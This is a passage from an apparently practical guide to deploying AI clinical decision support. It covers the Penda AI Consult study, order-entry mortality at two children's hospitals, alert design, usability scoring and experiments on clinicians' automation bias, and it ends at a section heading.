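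This trigger works only if clinicians write their notes during the visit. Some of Penda's clinicians wrote them afterwards, so a patient might have collected the medicines before the tool had anything to check. No change to the software could fix that, so Penda coached these clinicians to record each step before moving to the next. For some, this was a major change in how they worked.

Leaving a field is also an imperfect sign that the clinician has finished a task. One clinician complained that after giving a single immediate dose of a drug, they got a red alert saying the treatment was incomplete. The rest of the plan may not have been in the record yet. Another said the tool kept changing its approach to treatment. The tool ran often enough for clinicians to notice such changes. In the 2025 study, they received 155,450 responses over 20,589 visits, an average of between seven and eight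 per visit.

### Red, yellow and green

The tool gives each response a colour. Green means it found no concerns, and the clinician sees a tick. Yellow means a moderate concern and appears as a bell, which the clinician can open or ignore. Red means a possible danger to the patient and appears as an interruptive alert, but the clinician can acknowledge it and keep their original decision.

Penda's first design had only the red alerts. Testing showed that many useful suggestions were not serious enough to justify stopping a clinician, so the team added a yellow level. It added the green tick to show clinicians when they could go on. Without the tick, they were waiting in case an alert appeared, because an empty screen could mean either that the model had found nothing wrong or that it was still working.

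Penda had no numerical alert threshold to adjust, so it defined the alert colours, with examples of each, in the prompt (the written instructions the model receives with each case). Missing vital signs set off a red alert because a clinician can't safely choose tests or make a diagnosis without them. Early versions also gave red alerts for gaps in the patient's history. The missing questions were reasonable, but asking them all and recording the answers would have changed clinicians' work too much, so the team relaxed the rule. The team also stopped the tool from requesting blood pressure readings for children, which Penda doesn't routinely take.

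Testing also exposed a loop of repeated alerts. A red alert about the main complaint could appear while a clinician was still typing the clinical notes. When the clinician clicked to acknowledge it, the software treated the notes as finished and sent them to the model, which returned another red alert because they were incomplete. Acknowledging that alert could start the process again. Engineers then changed the software so that acknowledging an alert no longer sent the notes to the model.

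The loop was unrelated to the quality of the model's medical knowledge, and a test on finished records would have missed it. To find this kind of fault, testers have to type a case at normal speed and let alerts arrive as they type.

### Getting the answer back in under three seconds

Penda chose OpenAI's GPT-4o for AI Consult largely because it was fast. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, do better on difficult health questions. But Korom and colleagues explain that Penda put speed first because clinicians would not act on advice that came too late. Some of the stronger models that OpenAI released in 2025 were also not available during the study. A team starting now should time current models on its own cases rather than copy Penda's choice.

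During the first month of use, Penda's staff watched clinicians at every site and found that the tool responded much more slowly than it had in testing, because many clinicians were sending requests to the model at once. Penda rewrote the code and brought the average response time below three seconds.

With seven or eight responses per visit, a clinician who waited for every one would wait about 23 seconds in total if each took three seconds, and about two and a half minutes if each took 20. AI Consult runs in the background so clinicians can keep working, but a late alert may concern something they have already discussed with the patient.

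An average can also hide long delays. If 19 responses take two seconds each and one takes 20, the average is still only 2.9 seconds. A hospital should therefore measure the slowest responses at its busiest hour and decide what clinicians will see if no answer comes.

The time limit depends on how soon the clinician takes the next step that is hard to reverse. A team can watch a few clinicians and time the gap between the action that triggers the advice and that step. If clinicians usually tell the patient about a drug 15 seconds after entering it, a three-second response leaves 12 seconds to read the advice, and a 20-second response is too late. A list of patients to phone tomorrow could take an hour to prepare without harm.

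Fast advice also has to appear reliably on the clinician's screen. During the first month, an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen died after a visit in which AI Consult had produced several red alerts, which recommended checking the child's breathing again and giving oxygen. At that stage the alerts did not appear reliably, and Penda was not yet recording whether clinicians acknowledged them, so nobody knows whether the clinician saw them.

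### What the 2025 study found

Penda and OpenAI studied the second version at 15 clinics from 30 January to 18 April 2025. Penda randomly assigned half the clinicians at each clinic to have access to it. After some clinicians left the company, 57 had the tool and 49 did not. For the second group, the tool ran and logged its output but did not display it.

Korom and colleagues report a total of 39,849 visits, but the two groups in their table add up to 39,579. Two digits were probably transposed, since OpenAI lists 20,859 visits in the AI group and the table lists 20,589. The error does not affect the findings.

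A panel of 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, reviewed the written records of 5,666 randomly chosen visits. They did not know which clinicians had the tool, or that the study concerned AI. They scored the history, tests, diagnosis and treatment from 1 to 5, and a score of 1 or 2 counted as an error. The table shows how much less often errors occurred in the group with AI Consult, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

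| Part of the visit | First month | From 1 March |
|---|---|---|
| History | 17% (5% to 27%) | 32% (22% to 41%) |
| Tests | 14% (3% to 24%) | 10% (1% to 19%) |
| Diagnosis | 6% (−6% to 17%) | 16% (7% to 24%) |
| Treatment | 4% (−3% to 11%) | 13% (7% to 18%) |

The main results cover visits from March onwards, after clinicians had had a month to get used to the tool. These percentages are relative reductions. Calculated from the published figures, about 35% of visits without the tool had a diagnostic error, compared with 29% of visits with it. About 57% of visits without the tool had a treatment error, compared with 49% with it. Clinicians would need to use the tool in about 18 visits to avoid one diagnostic error, and in about 14 to avoid one treatment error. That is a worthwhile gain from one tool, but the raters still found a treatment error in nearly half the visits with it.

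The physician raters could judge only what clinicians wrote down. AI Consult prompts clinicians to write more, and by the end of the study a typical note was about 600 characters long in the AI group and 490 in the other. If two clinicians both looked in a child's ears but only one recorded it, the raters might have marked the other down for an incomplete examination. The difference in documentation probably accounts for part of the large improvement in history-taking. It is a less convincing explanation for the fall in wrong prescriptions that the raters also found.

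When two raters assessed the same visit, they often disagreed on whether it contained an error. Their agreement was only modestly better than chance, with kappa values of 0.22 to 0.29, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Because the raters didn't know which group a visit came from, their disagreement is more likely to have hidden a real difference between the groups than to have created a false one.

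OpenAI's role is a stronger reason for caution. The company made the model, paid for the study, selected the physicians, advised Penda on developing the tool, and took part in the analysis and writing. Random allocation and hidden group membership limit how much this could have affected the ratings, but a company with a commercial interest still helped choose what to measure and how to present it.

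Fewer recorded errors do not guarantee healthier patients. About eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they were not feeling better. This difference could easily be due to chance, and Penda reached fewer than 40% of patients. A later randomised trial, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), found no significant reduction in treatment failures.

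The tool also appears to have lengthened visits, which had a median of 16.4 minutes in the AI group and 13.0 in the other. For a clinician who sees 20 patients a day, an extra 3.4 minutes per visit adds up to 68 minutes. The gap was widest in visits where the tool ran many times, which suggests that clinicians spent the extra time on its advice. Some of that time may instead have gone to notes they used to write after the patient left, because Penda had asked them to write notes during the visit.

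### Visits "left in red"

Clinicians did not act on many of the first red alerts. Penda tracked this with its "left in red" rate, the share of visits in which the tool's final response in any category was red. If a clinician gets a red alert about a missing pulse and enters the pulse, the tool runs again and will probably return yellow or green. But if the clinician acknowledges the alert and changes nothing, the visit stays red.

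Because the tool was also running silently for the other clinicians, Penda could calculate the same rate for visits where nobody saw the alerts. At the start of the study, the rate was 35–40% in both groups, so showing the alerts was making almost no difference. Penda's reviewers checked the red alerts and found them generally good. The remaining explanations were that clinicians weren't seeing the alerts, weren't reading them, or were deciding not to follow them.

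From March, Penda worked on all three. Respected clinicians at each clinic explained how they used the tool and coached colleagues every week. Training sessions covered real cases where someone had acted on a red alert and improved the patient's care. Each clinician also saw their own left-in-red rate and how it ranked against their peers' rates, which surprised many of them. The rate fell to 20% in the AI group and stayed at about 40% in the other group.

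Clinicians also began to make fewer of the mistakes that set off red alerts. The share of visits in which the first response in any category was red fell from 45% to 35% in the AI group, while it stayed at 45–50% among clinicians who never saw the responses.

Coaching probably explains much of the improvement, but Penda had also made the tool faster and the alerts more reliable by then. The reductions in diagnostic and treatment errors grew after the first month, but the confidence intervals for the two periods overlap, and the reduction in testing errors did not grow. The clinicians with the highest left-in-red rates got worse again towards the end, and Korom and colleagues suspect these clinicians had lost interest in the tool.

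Another hospital could use the same measure if it first checks that visits ending red contain more errors. At Penda, the physicians found diagnostic errors in 46% of visits that ended red for diagnosis, 35% of those that ended yellow and 21% of those that ended green. Treatment errors followed the same pattern. For tests, the error rates were 29%, 33% and 31%, in the same order, so the colour did not track quality, and coaching clinicians to clear those alerts would have wasted their time. Clinicians under pressure to lower their rate of red visits might also learn which phrases turn a red alert green, so somebody should read a sample of the notes.

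### Order entry at two children's hospitals

An older case shows how much harm a slow system might do when patients need treatment within minutes. In October 2002 the Children's Hospital of Pittsburgh introduced order-entry software, which doctors use to order drugs and tests by computer instead of on paper, to prevent medication errors. The hospital switched every department over in six days.

Han, Carcillo and colleagues (2005), in *Unexpected Increased Mortality After Implementation*, studied 1,942 children transferred from other hospitals for specialised care. Mortality was 2.8% (39 of 1,394) in the 13 months before the launch and 6.6% (36 of 548) in the five months after it. After adjustment for other differences between the children, the odds of death were 3.28 times as high after the launch (95% confidence interval 1.94 to 5.55).

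Joseph Carcillo, one of the researchers, described the practical problems in an interview, *Study: Implementation of CPOE can raise mortality* (2006). The Hospitalist's *Code Pink* (2006) lists other problems the researchers reported. Together they show that a child in intensive care could face many small delays.

| Task | After the launch |
|---|---|
| Preparing for a child on the way | Doctors could not enter orders until the child had arrived and staff had registered them |
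| Writing an order | It took 10 to 20 clicks, where a handwritten order had taken seconds; the hospital had no working sets of ready-made orders |
| Starting the order | A nurse had to activate it in the computer |
| Getting the drug | The pharmacy had to process the order first; nurses could no longer take urgent drugs straight from a cabinet on the unit |
| Changing the plan | Doctors could not add orders while the pharmacist had the record open |
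| Watching the child | Doctors and nurses spent more time away from the bedside, and the computers sometimes froze |

Suppose a child in shock needs six drugs, one after another, and each order takes two minutes longer than before. The last drug is then 12 minutes late. For a child on a general ward who needs a routine antibiotic, the same two minutes would hardly matter. Carcillo similarly thought that the software made sense for patients who did not need drugs urgently, and that it had been designed for them.

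The study can't prove that the software caused the deaths, because it compared two periods, and the second was short and fell in the autumn and winter. Mortality was still higher after the launch than in the same five months of the previous year, which makes the season a less likely explanation. Schneider, Spooner and colleagues (2006), in *Perceived Increase in Mortality After Process and Policy Changes*, objected that the hospital had changed several things at once, including where it dispensed drugs and how far apart doctors and nurses worked while writing orders. That is a fair objection to blaming the software alone, but it doesn't do much to reassure a hospital planning a launch, since new software usually brings new procedures.

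The launch was also poorly timed. According to the commentary *Does Computerized Physician Order Entry (CPOE) Kill Sick Kids?* (2007), staff had their training three months before they first used the system. Another study at the same hospital found that harm from drugs fell significantly after the launch. Managers who looked only at that result would have considered the project a success.

A children's hospital in Seattle later installed the same order-entry system and saw no rise in deaths. Del Beccaro, Jeffries and colleagues (2006), in *Computerized Provider Order Entry Implementation*, compared mortality in its intensive care unit during the 13 months before and after the launch. Mortality was 4.2% before and 3.5% after, which was not a statistically significant difference. Among children transferred from other hospitals, the group most like those in Pittsburgh, it was 9.6% before (12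 deaths among 125 children) and 6.3% after (10 among 159). With so few deaths, the study is weak evidence that the system saved lives, but it shows no sign of a rise like Pittsburgh's.

Seattle launched second, so leaders from the two hospitals were able to meet beforehand to work out what had gone wrong at the first, according to AHRQ PSNet's *Computerized provider order entry implementation* (2011), a summary from a US government patient-safety service. Seattle then prepared standard sets of orders so that doctors could enter them faster. It also kept a way to get emergency drugs without using the computer, and told doctors and nurses to keep talking face to face.

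In Ammenwerth, Talmon and colleagues' *Impact of CPOE on mortality rates* (2006), seven specialists compared the two studies and concluded that the results do not contradict each other, because the hospitals had introduced the software so differently and the researchers had used different methods. Later results varied too. Lucile Packard Children's Hospital Stanford's *Stanford/Packard Study Shows For First Time Decrease In Mortality* (2010) reported a 20% fall in deaths after the hospital introduced order entry, though other improvements may have contributed. *Impact of computerized physician order entry (CPOE) system* (Al-Dorzi, Tamim and colleagues, 2011) found no change in deaths among adults in intensive care.

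Given this history, a hospital adding AI advice to urgent care can take two precautions. It can time a few urgent tasks, such as giving a child in shock the first drug, before the launch and again in the first days after it. It can also let staff bypass any alert that blocks their work and answer it after treating the patient.

### Summaries sent before the clinic opens

When a clinician needs to prepare for a decision rather than check one, the advice can arrive hours ahead. Radiation oncologists often have years of scans, reports and notes to read before an appointment. *The Daily Dose* (Holmes, Mastroleo and colleagues, 2026) describes a service of the same name that summarises these records at the Mayo Clinic's sites in Arizona, Florida and Minnesota. The service starts at 5 a.m., finds each doctor's appointments for the day and emails a short summary for every patient. For new patients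 and consultations, it also lists clinical trials the patient might be able to join.

During the evaluation the service used GPT-4o, as AI Consult did, but gave it far more work. To suggest trials, the model builds a timeline of the patient's illness, runs two to five searches, and checks the patient against the entry criteria of each trial it finds. This would take too long during a consultation, so the service runs at 5 a.m. If a summary fails, the software can try up to three more times before the clinic opens.

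Doctors can read the email when it suits them, so it doesn't interrupt anyone. It resembles the weekly lists that prompted cancer doctors at the University of Pennsylvania to discuss patients' wishes, except that it mostly provides information, and the doctor decides what to do with it.

A month after the launch, Holmes and colleagues surveyed 110 users, and 55 replied. Of these, 53% used the summaries daily and another 31% a few times a week. Respondents' estimates of the time they saved varied widely.

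| Time saved per day | Respondents |
|---|---|
| None | 12 (22%) |
| Less than 5 minutes | 18 (33%) |
| 5 to 10 minutes | 10 (18%) |
| 10 to 20 minutes | 8 (15%) |
| More than 20 minutes | 7 (13%) |

More than half of respondents saved less than five minutes a day or no time. Holmes and colleagues estimate the total saving at about 560 minutes a day. If everyone in the other groups saved the midpoint of their range, the seven people in the last row would have to save about 46 minutes each to reach that total. If those seven saved 20 minutes each, the total would be 380 minutes, or about seven per respondent. The reported savings are guesses by the half of users who chose to reply, and nobody timed them at work.

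Doctors who found the summaries helpful often mentioned days when they were covering for a colleague. A doctor who has treated a patient for six weeks already knows most of what a summary contains, while a stand-in would have to read the record from the beginning. Holmes and colleagues describe the service as relatively expensive to run, so a department with a limited budget could start by producing summaries only for new patients and for doctors who are covering.

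The service also had the least information about new patients, because it could not retrieve records from other hospitals. A patient who comes to the Mayo Clinic for a second opinion may have had most of their tests elsewhere. Users reported that some summaries were wrong or left out critical facts, and that the service suggested trials the patient could not join. A doctor who has to check every statement against the record may save no time. The team has since developed a second version that can read outside records.

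A summary delivered early can also be out of date by the time the doctor needs it. If a scan report arrives at nine, a summary written at five won't include it for the ten o'clock appointment. The email should state when the service last read the record, and the software could check for new results shortly before each appointment and send an update only if it finds any.

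## Designing the screen and testing it with clinicians

Advice that reaches the right clinician in time still has to make sense at a glance. Staff at the large health system described earlier spent about five seconds on each interruptive alert, enough to read about 20 words at a typical speed of 240 words a minute. Those words should cover what may be wrong, how certain the prediction is and what to do next. The reasons can go underneath.

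### Rewriting a poor alert

Here is an invented sepsis alert for a nurse on a surgical ward.

> SEPSIS ALERT. Score 14.3 exceeds threshold of 14.0. Multiple risk factors detected; see model details. Review patient and consider appropriate management. Enter a reason to close this window.

A better version might look like this.

> **Possible sepsis: see Mrs Hart, bed 12, within 15 minutes**
> About 1 in 8 alerts like this is correct.
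> Since noon: temperature up to 38.7°C, pulse up to 118, systolic blood pressure down from 134 to 98.
> Not included: blood count (none since yesterday), nurses' and doctors' notes.
> Buttons: *Page the ward doctor* / *Seen, no sign of infection* / *Remind me in 15 minutes*

| Change | Reason |
|---|---|
| "Possible sepsis" replaces the score | A score of 14.3 means little to someone who doesn't know the scale |
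| The patient's name and bed come first | A nurse returning from an interruption could otherwise go to the wrong patient |
| "See within 15 minutes" replaces "consider appropriate management" | The nurse can do it without asking anyone, and knows how soon |
| The alert gives the share of alerts that are correct | The nurse knows to check the patient before assuming the alert is right |
| Three recent changes replace "multiple risk factors" | The nurse can confirm all three at the bedside |
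| It lists what the tool lacks | The nurse may already know something that settles the question |
| Buttons replace the typed reason | One click starts the next step or records why none is needed |

The figure of 1 in 8 matches the 13% of alerts that were correct at the University of Michigan, and a hospital should use a figure from its own alerts. The figure is also an average, and risk varies between patients. Mrs Hart's blood pressure has fallen a long way, so her risk is probably higher than that of most patients the tool flags. With enough past alerts, the hospital could give separate figures for high and low scores.

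Interviews with clinicians support most of these changes. *Task-Technology Fit of Artificial Intelligence-based clinical decision support systems* (Parsons, Zuiderwijk and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 21 interview studies. Clinicians in several doubted that a percentage was much use for an individual patient, though it could help them decide whom to see first. An emergency doctor said of one sepsis score that "most of us ignore it" because it had not helped with what to do next. Soon after launch, an Austrian delirium tool switched from percentages to three risk levels, much like AI Consult's three colours. Staff found the levels easier to act on.

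Clinicians generally responded better to tools that recommended something specific, such as a drug dose or a laboratory test, but the recommendation had to be realistic. An intensive care doctor compared the tiny dose of fluid one tool recommended to "sprinkling water" on the patient. Only eight of the studies covered tools in real use, so many of these opinions come from people trying a prototype.

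### Watching people use it

The people who wrote an alert can't judge whether it is clear, because they already know what it means. A test with clinicians can follow these steps.

1. Watch several shifts, including a night shift. Note which screen staff have open when the advice would appear, what they are doing, and how often somebody interrupts them.
2. Prepare about ten tasks from real cases. In some, the advice should be wrong or an important result missing.
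3. Recruit people who will receive the advice, including new and temporary staff. Enthusiasts who helped to design the tool don't count.
4. Run the tasks at an ordinary workstation. Halfway through some of them, ring the phone or ask about another patient.
5. Record the time until the first correct action, every wrong action, every missed alert and every piece of wrong advice that somebody follows. Don't help.
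6. Fix the worst problems and repeat the test with different people.

A test with a small group usually finds common problems but often misses rare ones. If a fault affects one user in five, a test with eight people has an 83% chance of revealing it. If it affects one in 20, the chance is only 34%.

Zhu, Sui and colleagues (2026) followed some of these steps in *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot*, a study of AICare, a clinical assistant used in Chinese hospitals. AICare estimates the risk that a dialysis patient will die within a year, or that a woman expecting twins or more will give birth early. It shows how the risk has changed over time and which measurements contributed most, along with a short summary by a language model. The researchers tested it with 16 doctors, nurses and students. After a ten-minute tutorial, each person assessed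 five cases with AICare and five from a plain summary of the record. Some began with AICare and others with the plain summary.

The researchers timed each case and included some in which the model was wrong. But each participant worked alone with a researcher in a quiet office, so the study can't show what happens when a nurse has to leave the screen halfway through a case.

### Computing a System Usability Scale score

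The 16 clinicians also completed the System Usability Scale, a standard questionnaire of ten statements, each rated from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The odd-numbered statements are favourable, and each earns the rating minus 1 in points, while the even-numbered ones are critical and earn 5 minus the rating. Multiplying the total points, at most 40, by 2.5 gives a score from 0 to 100. The table shows one invented nurse's answers, with the statements shortened.

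| Statement | Answer | Points |
|---|---|---|
| 1. I would use it often | 4 | 3 |
| 2. It is needlessly complex | 3 | 2 |
| 3. It is easy to use | 4 | 3 |
| 4. I would need technical help | 2 | 3 |
| 5. Its functions fit together well | 4 | 3 |
| 6. It is too inconsistent | 3 | 2 |
| 7. People would learn it quickly | 5 | 4 |
| 8. It is awkward to use | 4 | 1 |
| 9. I felt confident using it | 3 | 2 |
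| 10. I had a lot to learn first | 3 | 2 |
| Total | | 25 |

The nurse's score is 25 × 2.5 = 62.5. This is not a percentage of anything, such as tasks completed or satisfied users.

AICare's mean score was 63.9, which Zhu and colleagues call marginally acceptable. With 16 participants, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 57 to 71. The mean was 72 at a regional hospital and 55 to 56 in two departments of a national hospital, so the same screen may suit some workplaces much better than others.

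Questionnaire scoring is easy to get wrong. Zhu and colleagues report that many participants found AICare cumbersome, citing a score of 36 out of 100 on that statement after reversal. But the ten published item scores average about 57, not 63.9. They give exactly 63.9 if the critical statements had not yet been reversed and one missing answer was counted as zero. In that case, participants mostly disagreed that the tool was cumbersome. The interview complaints are clearer evidence, and they single out a part of the screen, which a questionnaire total cannot do. Several participants found the risk chart cluttered when it showed many measurements at once, and one nurse suggested making the main curve larger.

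The score also doesn't show whether people make better decisions with the tool. At the one hospital where the researchers compared accuracy, eight clinicians judged 25 of 40 cases correctly without AICare and 29 of 40 with it, a difference that could easily be chance. The three junior clinicians judged 11 of 15 correctly without it and 9 of 15 with it. These are far too few cases to show harm, but junior staff in the study also reported a lighter mental workload with the tool, and a hospital would want to know whether they were checking less.

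### A block on a dangerous drug pair

If clinicians ignore a clear warning, a hospital may be tempted to stop them from going ahead. In 2010, Strom and colleagues published a randomised trial of an almost complete block on prescribing warfarin, which prevents blood clots, together with trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, an antibiotic that makes bleeding more likely in patients taking warfarin.

*Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects* (Strom and Schinnar, 2011) describes a study of nearly 2,000 resident doctors and nurse practitioners at two Philadelphia hospitals. In the control group, a pharmacist phoned anyone who ordered a particular antibiotic together with a second drug, as hospital policy already required. In the other group, the computer blocked the order and displayed a message that the combination was "completely prohibited except in cases of urgent need" for the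 antibiotic. To override the block, a clinician had to phone the pharmacy or state that the antibiotic was to prevent a particular kind of pneumonia.

The block changed prescribing. Clinicians did not reorder the drug within ten minutes after 57% of the 194 alerts. In the control group, they did not reorder it within ten minutes on 13.5% of the 148 occasions when an alert would have appeared. The effect was largest in the first three months and then declined.

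It also delayed treatment for four patients. One waited three days for the antibiotic, and another, who was critically ill, did not get a preventive course of it. Two others went without warfarin, one for a day and one for three. Penn Medicine, the health system that ran the hospitals, said none of the four was harmed. The ethics board had at first questioned whether it was right to deny the control group such an obviously useful alert, but after six months it stopped the trial.

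Nobody knows whether the block did more good than harm, because the researchers did not compare bleeding in the two groups. At the control group's rate, about 85 fewer alerts would have ended without a reorder. But the 194 alerts concerned only 52 patients, so the block kept far fewer than 85 people from receiving the combination. The trial's measure of success was also flawed, because it would have counted giving up on a drug the patient needed as the desired response.

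*The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a 2025 review of 69 studies, found that almost all reported better prescribing with alerts. Besides the Philadelphia trial, it mentions one other worrying result. Infections at the surgical site rose after a hospital introduced an alert to shorten courses of preventive antibiotics in heart surgery.

A forced stop is easiest to justify when the order is almost never right. Injecting the chemotherapy drug vincristine into the spinal fluid is usually fatal and has no medical use, so blocking the order can't delay needed treatment. Warfarin with this antibiotic is different, because a few patients need both and doctors can monitor their clotting closely. For such a pair, the first screen could warn of the danger, offer another antibiotic and let the doctor proceed after ordering a blood test. If the hospital still wants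 a block, it needs a way to override it within a minute at any hour, and a pharmacist to follow up on every blocked order the same day. A prediction that is correct only one time in eight is far too unreliable to justify blocking an order.

### What happens when the advice is wrong

A clinician who can override a tool may still follow its mistakes. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) ran the best-known experiment on this kind of automation bias in diagnosis, reported in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*. They gave 457 American hospital clinicians written cases of acute respiratory failure and asked them to judge whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was responsible. Each clinician saw two cases without AI, three with predictions from a standard model and three with predictions from a deliberately biased one. One biased model, for example,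 gave a high probability of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over.

Half the clinicians also saw an explanation, a heat map laid over the chest X-ray to show which areas had influenced the model. Without AI, clinicians were right 73.0% of the time.

| Advice | Change without heat map | Change with heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

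The heat maps did not reliably protect clinicians from the biased model. The 2.3-point difference was not statistically significant, though the confidence interval includes a benefit of up to 7 points. Some of the maps should have alerted clinicians to the problem. In a picture accompanying the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the map for a supposed pneumonia highlights features outside the lungs, such as bone, and some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia. This raises doubts about the American rule that exempts some software from regulation if clinicians can review the basis for its advice.

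The same group tested whether hiding doubtful predictions is safer, in a study with 259 clinicians and similar cases. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) reports the effect on treatment decisions where the model was mostly wrong.

| | Correct decisions | Needed treatments missed |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% |
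| Wrong prediction shown | 50% | 41% |
| Prediction withheld | 55% | 42% |

When the tool withheld a prediction, it displayed a message that it "defers to you". Clinicians had confirmed beforehand that this message didn't indicate whether the patient had heart failure, yet they missed more treatments than with no AI. They may have taken the missing prediction as a sign that the patient didn't have the disease. Some tools described earlier also give no answer for poor images or early scores. They should display a message that the condition is still possible and include the check that would confirm it or rule it out.

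Experience only partly protects clinicians from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, an October 2026 review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the accuracy of inexperienced readers fell from 79.7% to 19.8%, and that of very experienced readers from 82.3% to 45.5%. After a few weeks, radiologists would probably stop trusting a tool that was wrong this often, so these figures may exaggerate the danger in practice.

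Language models have the same effect, even on doctors trained to question them. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a 2025 randomised trial, recruited 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the cases.

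Those doctors scored 73.3% for their diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% in the other group, an adjusted difference of 14 points. That difference is averaged over all six cases, so if the three unaltered cases were unaffected, scores on the altered ones fell by about 28 points. Looking at the advice was optional, but about 70% of the doctors did, according to NEJM Journal Watch.

### When the advice is right

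In another trial, summarised by NEJM Journal Watch, 92 doctors worked through five complex cases, and those with GPT-4 made significantly better decisions about tests and treatment than those with only conventional resources. They also took longer (*AI Consilium*, 2026). An earlier trial, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), found almost no benefit for diagnosis. The 50 doctors scored 76% with the model and 74% without it. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, the model on its own scored 16 points more than the doctors without it, so the doctors who had the model made little use of the good advice available to them.

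One explanation for these results is that clinicians follow some of the advice but aren't very good at telling when it is right. If so, the overall effect depends on how often the tool is wrong. In the 2023 experiment, clinicians gained 2.9 points from the standard model and lost 11.3 from the biased one, so the gains and losses would cancel out if the bias affected about 20% of patients. A model biased by age is therefore a far greater concern in a hospital where half the patients are over 80 than in one with young patients.

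In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 dermatology doctors answer 16 questions each, first alone and then after seeing a language model's answer with links to its sources. The doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers but also changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

The sources greatly affected whom the doctors believed. The table covers only decisions where the doctor and the model had disagreed and one of them was right.

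| Did the doctor think a source supported the model? | Adopted the model's correct answer | Kept their own correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 93 of 121 (77%) | 8 of 23 (35%) |
| No | 17 of 50 (34%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

The numbers in the last column are small. The doctors also judged the sources after reading the answer, so those already persuaded by it may have been more willing to think that a source supported it. Still, a link to a real guideline doesn't prove that the guideline supports the model's answer. A screen that shows the relevant sentence, with the guideline's date and the patients it covers, would at least make that easier to check.

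Asking clinicians for their own opinion first may help too. Researchers quoted in Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* found that people, including doctors, deferred more to AI advice when they saw it before deciding. However, *AI Consilium* describes a 2026 randomised trial in which doctors diagnosed better with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI's opinion came before or after their own. A tool could reasonably prompt clinicians for a working diagnosis before showing its advice on a difficult case, but this makes no sense for an alarm about a danger nobody has noticed.

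Most of this evidence comes from written cases, where a doctor can't examine the patient and mistakes harm nobody. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial with real patients that looked for signs that doctors copied the chatbot's reports. A classifier trained to tell from a specialist's notes whether the specialist had received a report did little better than guessing. This is somewhat reassuring about copying, but the researchers did not plant errors to see who would catch them. A hospital can do that safely with invented patients, which is why the test described earlier includes wrong advice.

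### Explanations and the time to read them

Clinicians often ask for explanations, mainly to help them decide what to do. In the studies that Parsons and colleagues reviewed, they wanted to know which factors had raised a patient's risk, especially factors they could change. An anaesthetist, for example, wanted to know what blood pressure to aim for. Being told that a patient's age had raised the risk was less useful. Clinicians also pointed out that many tools could not take account of notes, conversations or what clinicians saw at the bedside.

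Developers tend to offer different information from what clinicians want. In the Dutch interviews that Mingels and Penders reanalysed, clinicians wanted guidance on using and acting on the output in their own work, while AI experts concentrated on technical characteristics and performance figures. Developers should give performance figures to the committee that buys the tool and leave them off the nurse's screen.

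The explanations clinicians prefer do not always protect them. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Explainability and Integrability of Medical AI*, reviewed 22 studies and found that health professionals favoured explanations of individual cases and visual aids such as heat maps, but heat maps failed in the 2023 experiment. Another review, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, describes a study of 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans. AI predictions raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding a map of what had influenced the model raised it to 88.5%, which was not a significant further gain. Explanations did improve accuracy in *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, but all the advice in that study was correct, so any explanation that made people agree with it more would have improved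 accuracy.

Clinicians may also overestimate how well they resist bad advice. *Translating AI to the Bedside with Physician Buy-In* (Hwang, Hejazian and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 115 surveys. In 18 of them, 64–86% of doctors and trainees agreed that a doctor who disagreed with an AI would rely on their own judgement or ask a senior colleague. Yet the dermatology doctors gave up their correct answer in 17 of the 48 cases where the model was wrong.

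Reading an explanation properly takes time. *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals* concluded that some clinicians need substantial time to understand a model. Senior clinicians spent about 132 seconds on each case with AICare and 114 without it, though the difference could be due to chance. They also inspected the charts more than junior staff did. If a doctor spent an extra 18 seconds on each of the 76 alerts a day estimated earlier, that would add about 23 minutes a day. The surveys in Hwang and colleagues' review already include complaints about too many clicks and pop-ups, and about screens that won't advance until the doctor answers an alert.

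Some clinicians have no time to spare for a decision-support tool. One study in Liu and colleagues' review found that doctors in rural Chinese clinics saw many patients and were often interrupted. Their tool was designed for slower, more standardised consultations, and longer explanations would have made this mismatch worse. It also recommended tests and drugs that the clinics didn't have.

A practical compromise is to put two or three checkable facts in the alert and the full explanation one click away. The hospital can then count how often clinicians open the explanation. If they rarely do, the hospital can't rely on them to catch the tool's mistakes by reading it.

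## Running the tool silently, introducing it and watching it in use

The hospital needs to run the tool silently on live data, logging its output but hiding it from clinicians so that its mistakes don't affect care. Tests with invented cases can't show how the tool will behave on the hospital's own patients, whose results arrive late and in no fixed order. *STEP* (2026), which describes a system for silent trials in pathology departments, cites a review that found 75 silent evaluations of medical AI in 16 countries. The review also found that teams ran these trials in hugely different ways and that clear guidelines were lacking, according to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026).

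### A fault that only live data revealed

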